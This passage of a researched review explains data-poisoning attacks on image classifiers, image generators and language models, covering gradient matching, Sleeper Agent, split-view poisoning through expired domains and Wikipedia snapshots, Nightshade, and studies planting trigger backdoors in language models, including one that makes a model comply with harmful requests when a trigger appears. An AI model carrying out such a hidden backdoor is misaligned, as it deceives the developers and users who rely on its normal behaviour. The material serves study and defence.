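Shifting a picture slightly can undo a finely tuned change to its pixels. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network adds up a row of pixels using weights that alternate between 0.01 and −0.01. An attacker who raises each pixel with a positive weight by one level and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by one level adds 0.01 to the sum per pixel. If the victim then shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, the raised pixels get negative weights and the lowered pixels get positive ones, so each change subtracts 0.01 instead.

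To make the poisons survive augmentation, Geiping and colleagues applied a random shift, crop or flip to every poison at each step of their search. They computed the gradient for the transformed picture and traced it back through the transformation to the original pixels. This steered the search towards changes that work on average over many crops and flips. The success rate against victims who used augmentation rose to 91.25 per cent. According to the researchers, this method worked as well as an ensemble of eight surrogate networks, without the extra computation.

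### Success on small photographs

For their main comparison, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and wrong class from CIFAR-10. For each, they made 500 poisons and trained eight new victim networks on them. They also ran the same search procedure with the objectives of two earlier attacks, so that only the quantity being minimised differed.

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
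|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |

Feature collision worked about half the time on the six-layer network but on only one victim in 80 on the ResNet-18, so an attack that looks strong on a small network may be nearly useless on a larger one. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair, because Huang and colleagues had designed it for smaller pixel changes and slight shifts in colour.

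These poisons could change each pixel by up to 16 levels on the ResNet-18 and, except for MetaPoison's, by up to 32 on the smaller network. The benchmark allows only 8. Under its rules, gradient matching succeeded 45 per cent of the time on a ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used, 36 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised the ResNet-18 rate to 55 per cent but did not improve the rate on VGG11.

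A mixed ensemble with two surrogates of each design succeeded 49, 38 and 35 per cent of the time on the three victims. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can therefore hedge by using several designs. However, the ensemble included every victim's design, so the result doesn't show how well the poisons would work on a design outside it.

### A thousand classes and a commercial service

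Gradient matching made it practical to poison ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues could download a network already trained on the clean dataset, and they needed less than four GPU-hours to make the poisoned images. When they altered 0.05 per cent of the training images by at most 8 levels per pixel, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. In one case, altered pictures of Labrador retrievers made the network classify a photograph of an otter as a Labrador.

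The researchers trained only one victim for each of their ten ImageNet cases, so 80 per cent means eight successes out of ten. The budget of 0.05 per cent is about 640 images in a training set of about 1.28 million, and the attack places all of them in the class that the attacker wants the network to choose. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, so the attacker controlled roughly half the images in the Labrador class. At 0.1 per cent, the budget in several of their other ImageNet tests, the attacker would control nearly the whole class.

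Huang and colleagues had noted this limit, pointing out that each class in a balanced 1,000-class dataset makes up only 0.1 per cent of the data. They spread poisons equally over all ten classes of CIFAR-10. With 10 per cent of the training set poisoned, the network gave the target the attacker's label 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

Both teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network on a customer's images without revealing the network's design. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time with 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet with 0.1 per cent of its images poisoned and allowed changes of up to 32 levels, four times as large as in the otter example. They trained five models for one target. All five ranked the attacker's label among their five most likely answers, but only one ranked it first. Even though the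 researchers chose all the training data themselves, this is weak evidence of a practical threat.

Like feature collision, gradient matching is designed to target one specific image, and Souri and colleagues write that it often fails with more than one.

### Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues solved much of this problem for backdoors, where the target is any picture of a certain class with a trigger on it. Their hidden-trigger attack, Sleeper Agent, replaces the loss on one target with an average over $K$ training images from that class, each carrying the trigger $p$:

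$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_k+p,\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The attacker then alters images of the chosen class so that their gradient lines up with the gradient of this average.

With a ResNet-18 and 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, matching alone succeeded on 34 per cent of test images with the trigger. The success rate rose to 85 per cent when the attack also altered the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during the search. Retraining kept the poisons from depending on a network trained only on clean images. The success rate was 25 per cent with 50 poisons and 72 per cent with 250. Reducing the limit on pixel changes from 16 levels to 8 lowered the rate from 85 per cent to 37.

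Sleeper Agent also did not always work on other designs. Poisons made with one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time on two other designs, and poisons made with an ensemble that excluded the victim's design averaged 54 per cent. On ImageNet, with 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 44 per cent of images with the trigger. The researchers warn that results vary widely, from success on nearly every image with the trigger to success on very few, partly because the object in some classes fills most of the picture and outweighs the trigger.

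### Reruns and easy targets

The success rates above date from 2020 and 2021, and later reruns of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 have produced different rates. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks and found that the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, in its September 2026 version, reports an average of 79 per cent for attacks on images of aeroplanes, with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned.

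Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of targets. The 2026 experiment used 100 photographs of aeroplanes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight victims for every combination. The attack fooled all eight victims in 59 per cent of the 900 combinations, but in 17 per cent it succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time. A study that happens to draw ten easy targets will therefore report a much higher success rate than one that draws ten difficult ones.

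Like feature collision and bullseye polytope, gradient matching works better on targets that clean networks classify inconsistently during training. The success rate was about 94 per cent for the least consistent targets, but fell as low as 47 per cent for the most consistent ones, depending on the wrong class the attacker chose. This attacker had the advantage of knowing the victim's clean training data, design and training method.

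The wrong class matters because a picture may be close to one class and far from another. To predict which is easiest, the researchers take a clean network with parameters $\theta_c$ and ask how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the answer:

$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\;f(x_t,\;\theta_c-\eta\,g_t)=y_{\text{adv}}\big\}$$

Suppose "aeroplane" leads "ship" by 3 points and "frog" by 6, and a step of size 1 towards either wrong class would reduce the gap by 10 points. If the effect grows in proportion to the step, $\delta$ is 0.3 for "ship" and 0.6 for "frog", so "ship" should be easier to force. A developer can compute $\delta$ from the finished network without the training data.

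The researchers' second measure is the smallest share of poison that could lead training to settle on the exact parameters reached by that step. It helps rank targets, but developers shouldn't treat it as a safety margin, because other parameter values might change the same answer with less poison.

### Newer attacks and architectures

Gradient matching is also one of the test attacks in *SAGE*, but newer methods have overcome some of the obstacles it was designed around. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents a way to compute how the poisons affect the outcome of an entire training run, rather than two steps or one fixed network. In each round, the method trains a new network from random values on the poisoned data, traces the result back to the poisons and improves them. The experiment aimed to lower overall test accuracy, so it doesn't show how much better the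 method would do against a single target. Running a complete training run every round would also take a lot of computation on ImageNet.

*Checkerboard* (2026) creates a backdoor without a surrogate network. It derives its trigger, a checkerboard pattern of pixels, from a formula based on the general statistics of natural images. The attacker adds the pattern to correctly labelled pictures. This requires far less work than Sleeper Agent, but it leaves the pattern in the training images, where an inspector could look for it.

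As with feature collision, the single-target success rates on known designs come from convolutional networks. The best evidence that similar poisoning affects vision transformers comes from a harmless use. *Data Taggants* (2024) describes a way for the owner of a dataset to check whether somebody else has trained on it. The owner alters 0.1 per cent of the images so that networks trained on the dataset respond in a recognisable way to secret test inputs. This worked on vision transformers trained on ImageNet with up-to-date methods, and the effect persisted in a run of 800 passes through the data. But the check pools the answers to several secret inputs, so it can succeed even if the poisoning changes each answer only somewhat more often than chance. An attacker who wants a transformer to misclassify one particular photograph would need a much stronger effect.

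## Image and text collections gathered from the open web

The ImageNet experiments began with the poisoned examples already in the training set. An outsider would first have to get them there, which is hard when the dataset is closed and hand-labelled, as The Economist describes for safety-critical systems. It may be much easier when a developer gathers pictures and text from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten widely used image datasets an outsider could have controlled, and how much that would have cost.

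### Lists of addresses that outlive their websites

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the pictures from the original websites. Size is one reason for not distributing the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other reasons.

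The images at the listed web addresses can change even though the list itself does not. Even if the maintainer checked the images when making the list, a developer who downloads the dataset a year later gets whatever the addresses return by then. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning. The attack is practical because website owners rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, someone else can register the name and choose what appears at the old addresses.

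The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022 and calculated how many images someone could control by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | Share on expired domains | Share controllable for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
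| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for 60 dollars a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released.

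This attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90 per cent of the addresses the researchers controlled. Even so, in six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

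They poisoned none of them. Their server answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, which the usual download tools skip. On each domain's home page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that anyone had already used the method, looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one in CC3M, owned by a domain reseller who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. About 183 million of the dataset's pictures had changed since release, mostly for innocent reasons, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of the domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

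### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Text datasets often include Wikipedia, where editors undo much of the vandalism within minutes. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. If an attacker adds a false sentence to an article just before it is copied, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

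In 2022 the process that copied Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot went through them in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined these estimates with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undo changes, and calculated that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the highest figure was 25.3 per cent.

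The 6.5 per cent figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit to Wikipedia succeeds. Nobody could poison that share of the whole site, because administrators would block an account that vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles, but an attacker interested in one article could try again at the next snapshot. The researchers made no edits to test this. They informed Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

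### Hashes, random order and delay

Carlini and colleagues recommend using a cryptographic hash for each picture to defend against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different code. The list's maintainer publishes the hashes with the list, and the download tool discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

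Rejecting pictures that don't match their original hashes also removes those that websites changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing them or saving them in a new format. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose 1.8 million pictures, probably almost all harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

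After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check is optional, and Carlini and colleagues say that many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Two older face datasets also had published hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

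One of the paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without it since they first published their results. The reviewer is right that the attack reveals no new flaw in security technology, but developers who use these datasets are still exposed to it.

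Hashes also can't detect pictures that were poisoned before the keeper listed them, because a matching hash proves only that a picture hasn't changed since then. General web crawls, such as Common Crawl, have the further problem that pages change all the time and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order. Suppose copying takes $T$ hours and editors need $\Delta$ hours to undo a malicious edit. An attacker who doesn't know when the process will reach the article then fails with a probability of about

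$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}=1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.90$$

where 2.5 hours is the average for the English edition and copying is spread over a day. This costs little, but it protects less well against someone who keeps restoring the edit or who chooses an article that few people watch.

A more thorough remedy is to delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A five-minute delay would remove 50 per cent of bad edits, and a one-day delay would remove 90 per cent. However, the snapshot would be a day older, and Wikipedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

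### Three pairs among three million

Poisoning 0.01 per cent of a dataset can be more than enough to attack models that learn from captioned pictures, though it would be far too little for most of the attacks on image classifiers described so far. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested this on CLIP, a type of model that many developers use to classify pictures and filter datasets.

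CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the other does the same for a text $t$, giving $g(t)$. Training brings the numbers for a picture and its own caption closer together and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, the developer writes a short description $t_i$ of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose description fits best:

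$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\,\langle f(x),\,g(t_i)\rangle$$

Nobody reads through millions of captions, so the attacker can add the target picture with false captions, a crude method that most research on image classifiers rules out. Training can also fit a false pair by changing the model's representation of the caption, which leaves the picture correctly classified. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the target with several different captions about the wrong class, because it is then easier for the model to change its representation of one picture than of all the captions.

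They trained 32 models on CC3M. With three poisoned pairs among the three million, the models gave the target the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible classes, 40 per cent of the time. On a set of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20 per cent of the time. A backdoor needed more poisoned pairs. With 300, or 0.01 per cent of the data, a patch covering about half of one per cent of a picture produced the attacker's label 50 per cent of the time. Poisoning did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy.

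Adding clean data weakened the attack less than one might expect. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about as strong in a training set of three million pairs as in one of 50,000. With 75, it began to weaken only above a million pairs. Larger models were also easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. To save computation, Carlini and Terzis made these comparisons by measuring how similarly the model encoded two pictures with the patch, instead of counting wrong answers. Researchers later reported a similar pattern for language models, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor across a wide range of model sizes.

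Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it hosts but not their captions, which are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this limit would protect LAION-400M. Working on their own copy of the dataset, they replaced only pictures that came from domains for sale and had captions that already suited the attack. In ten cases, they replaced 1,000 such pictures with a single target picture to get it misclassified. This worked 60 per cent of the time. In another ten, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe, which worked 90 per cent of the time.

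Each case used 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and the domains for each group of ten would have cost at most 1,000 dollars. The success rates are rough because each group had only ten targets and only one model was trained. Even so, the experiment combines two results that earlier work had kept separate, by using only data that an outsider could have controlled and showing that a model would learn from it. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review from January 2026, still describes this type of learning as open to poisoning and backdoors.

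### Pictures that artists poison themselves

Artists can poison training data without buying expired domains, because they already control pictures that developers collect. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that alters an artist's pictures before they go online. An image generator trained on enough of the altered pictures will draw the wrong thing.

Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small share of these concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs of pictures and captions, more than 92 per cent of the nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each. An attacker targeting one noun therefore has to outweigh only the pictures captioned with that noun or related words.

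Shan and colleagues first tried pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Training on a thousand such pairs usually made an image generator draw a cat when asked for a dog. But software that checks whether captions fit their pictures detected 89 per cent of these pairs.

Nightshade keeps the true caption and alters the picture instead. It starts from a real photograph $x$ of a dog and a picture $x^a$ of a cat that a generator has drawn, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

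$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\big)$$

$F$ gives the features the generator computes from a picture. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and the second term penalises changes above the limit $p$. This is feature collision applied to a generator. A poisoned picture still looks like a dog to people, but it trains the generator to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Real photographs of dogs vary widely, so their effects on training partly cancel out. The poisoned pictures all push the generator towards a typical cat, which makes each one more effective.

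The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion XL, updating the finished model with 100,000 new pairs. When 100 of those pairs were poisoned, 85 per cent of the pictures for the poisoned word showed something else, compared with less than 8 per cent for a clean model. With 200 poisoned pairs, this rose to 96 per cent. Closely related words such as "puppy" were affected almost as much, so users could not avoid the poison by rephrasing. When the poisoned pairs were made with a different generator from the one attacked, 200 of them still succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time.

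A small number of poisons is enough only if the update is also small. About 0.1 per cent of LAION-Aesthetic concerns dragons or closely related subjects, so an update of 100,000 pairs would contain roughly 100 of them. Adding 100 poisons would make half of the update's dragon material poisoned. For a model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that an attack needs about 2 per cent as many poisons as there are clean pictures of the subject. If that held for all 600 million pairs, an attack on "dragon" would take about 12,500 poisons. Artists could produce that many, since people downloaded the program 250,000 times in five days, but they would have to agree on a subject and on what should replace it.

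The researchers' most striking claim is that many small attacks can ruin an image generator completely. When they poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. Together, however, these attacks added 25,000 poisoned examples to 100,000 clean pairs, so a fifth of the data was poisoned.

### Can a developer remove Nightshade?

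Shan and colleagues also tried to remove their own poisons. Discarding pictures that a clean model finds unusually hard to learn and discarding pairs whose captions fitted badly each caught 47 per cent of them. Each method lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5 points, because about 160 of the 300 poisons remained. Replacing all the captions with software-written ones lowered it by less than 6 points, because the new captions usually still mentioned a dog. After a poisoned model was trained on another 200,000 clean pairs, the attack still worked 84 per cent of the time.

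These results show that general-purpose filters perform poorly, but they are weak evidence that Nightshade would work against a developer determined to filter it out. The people who built Nightshade ran the tests, and they left open whether a caption checker adapted to its poisons would do better. It probably would, because anyone can run the released program on ordinary pictures and collect as many pairs of originals and poisons as a detector needs for training. The poison in an artist's picture is fixed once the picture is posted, even if somebody later builds a detector for it. The tests also used only models that the researchers trained or updated themselves, so they don't show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator.

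### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to lead AI companies' crawlers to a large supply of faulty training data, mostly computer code with logic errors (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies, but outsiders can't check this claim.

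This is indiscriminate poisoning, which usually takes far more data than an attack on one answer. Coding mistakes with no common pattern may do little harm, as with random wrong labels, but mistakes that share a pattern would be easier for developers to recognise. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many websites will take part or whether companies can easily remove the material.

That report contains no evidence of an effect on any model. As with the VirusTotal files, proof would require comparing models trained with and without the suspect material.

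### What large developers filter

According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, AI companies filter, clean and review their data long before training, which makes a commercial system hard to poison. This is plausible, but the article names no company and gives no source, so it doesn't show which poisons the filters stop.

Shan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that collectors of open image datasets usually removed only image-caption pairs whose captions were missing or matched the image poorly. Carlini and Terzis point out that such cleaning, like the removal of duplicates, was designed to reduce accidental noise, not to provide security. It does work against crude poison, as the 89 per cent figure for mislabelled cats shows.

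Human reviewers also miss many poisoned examples. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of those with altered features and correct labels. Faulty code may be easier to filter than faulty pictures because a developer can run it, but a program with a logic error often runs without an error message. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the largest companies deal with these problems in 2026.

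### Arguments over poisoning as protest

Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade as a way for artists to enforce their refusal to let companies train on their work. An artist can put a notice on a website asking crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and there is no reliable way to find out who has ignored it. A poisoned picture affects only the companies that use it. If taking pictures without permission becomes risky, companies have more reason to pay for them.

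This argument is strongest when artists alter only their own work, but even then the poisoning can harm people who did nothing wrong. Others may repost the picture without the notice, and a careful developer may then collect it in good faith. Anyone who uses a poisoned generator gets worse pictures, including people who have a licence for everything they ask it to imitate.

TechRadar's main objection is collateral damage. It warns that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models trained on narrower data with fewer checks, and that more false material online will worsen the errors critics already complain about. The article gives no example of such harm, and a hospital model trained on patient records would not learn from an illustrator's website. Harm is more likely to come from faulty code, because a programmer could copy a coding assistant's mistake into software that other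 people depend on.

In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can manipulate models by poisoning them, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. He also links to an article on whether poisoning is a new form of civil disobedience. The comparison is imperfect because civil disobedience is usually open and poisoning works best when nobody notices it.

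Shan and colleagues argue that a developer who learned to detect Nightshade would leave the altered pictures out of the training set, which is what the artists wanted. Similar filtering would defeat Poison Fountain, because its purpose is to damage the models.

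## Language models and the number of poisoned documents

Language models learn from the kind of web text that Poison Fountain tries to spoil. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). This challenged the assumption that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training text, often 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would mean writing about 155,000 long documents.

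### The next word as the label

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. This is supervised learning without an annotator, because the token that actually comes next serves as the label. For a text with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

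where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the true next token. Anyone who writes a document for the training set therefore writes its labels too.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in the training text. Suppose 10,000 clean documents continue the words "this vaccine is" with "safe", and an attacker adds 250 that continue them with "dangerous". A model that matched these frequencies would give "dangerous" a probability of 2.4 per cent. With 100,000 clean documents, the probability would be 0.25 per cent.

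Suppose the attacker's 250 documents instead contain a made-up word followed by gibberish. No other document contains the word, so gibberish follows it 100 per cent of the time, however much clean text the developer adds. The sticker on the stop sign had the same advantage. But a real network doesn't keep a table of frequencies. It needs enough examples of the made-up word to learn that gibberish follows it, despite the usual rules of language.

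### 72 poisoned models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research recommended for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text, and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds.

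Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce nonsense. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they retrieve its pages.

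The researchers measured success by having each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, with $\ell$ calculated on the model's own output. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. The text was already visibly damaged when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

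The 250 documents totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of each model's training text and roughly how much the trigger raised perplexity near the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
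| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack did not weaken even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. The smallest model had the highest poisoned share and was the least affected. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models finished with a rise of about 355 to 460. With 100, the attack failed at every model size, so there seems to be a threshold between 100 and 250.

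### Why more clean text made so little difference

Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison. Their results are consistent with this. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and in the two largest models it began to appear after 100 to 125.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, however, because the 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisons whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. One likely reason is the frequency argument above, since none of the extra text contradicts the trigger. Another possible reason is that each training step averages over one batch, so a poison's contribution to the update depends on the size of its batch, not the size of the training set. More clean text adds steps between poisons, which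 gives the model more time to forget them but doesn't reduce their contributions.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues studied how the poisons are spread. They took Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. This time the trigger was three Latin-sounding words, after which the model was meant to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At every share, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisons the model had already been trained on.

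When many poisons fell in the same batch, though, the attack required more of them. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. In a related test, they trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded after four batches of 1,024 examples each. The model took only four steps but trained on more than 4,000 poisons. If 250 poisoned documents were instead scattered over Pythia's full run of 143,000 batches, there would be about an 80% chance that no two landed in the same batch, and nearly every poison would get its own step.

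The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents. More generally, clean text offers little protection against a trigger it never contains. Even if a developer could guarantee that 99.99 per cent of a 260-billion-token training set was clean, the rest could still contain 26 million poisoned tokens, about 60 times what this attack used.

### Fine-tuning with a few dozen poisons

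After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, with a more dangerous aim. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal.

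The researchers increased the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisons needed hardly changed. They summarised the results in a fitted formula for the attack success rate, where $k$ is the number of poisons and $n$ the size of the training set:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisons when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results about as well, so this one is unreliable for much larger training sets.

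Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The attack that switched the language to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Changing the learning rate made more difference than adding clean data. With a training set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

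Ordinary tests would have missed these backdoors. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those without it. It behaved normally for 93 per cent of requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard tests of language and reasoning.

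An attacker would probably find it harder to get poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set than into web text. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, but add that few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining a model on poisoned text, a company trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. This further training may weaken or remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not give their 72 models this training, but they partly tested its effect on backdoors in their other models.

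More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. After five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered the attack's success rate by about the same amount. The attack still worked some of the time when training ended. In other runs, all the backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but the speed of their decline depended on how the researchers had spread the poisons. The researchers had only three such runs, so they drew no conclusion about which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest.

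Fine-tuning removed more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the bad behaviour needed fewer examples. To imitate safety training, the researchers taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30 per cent. For Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero.

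This imitation favoured the defender, because the researchers knew that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German and chose the examples accordingly. A real developer doesn't know what a backdoor does. But developers do train models to refuse harmful requests in general, which should help against a backdoor that makes a model comply with them.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and others poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters in a 2024 experiment. The gibberish backdoor survived two common kinds of later training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In the same year, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family that survived standard safety training, especially in the larger models. They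 used fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show whether 250 documents in the pretraining text would create an equally durable backdoor.

The evidence does not show that a few hundred documents can corrupt every language model, or that the corruption is permanent, although some popular accounts conclude both. Later training weakened or removed the backdoor in most of Souly and colleagues' tests, and they write that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. None of the 72 models trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas developers now often use many more.

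The planted behaviour also matters. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and a model can produce it without any new skill. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* likewise notes that a small number of documents could be enough only if they survive the developer's filtering.

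### Medical falsehoods without a trigger

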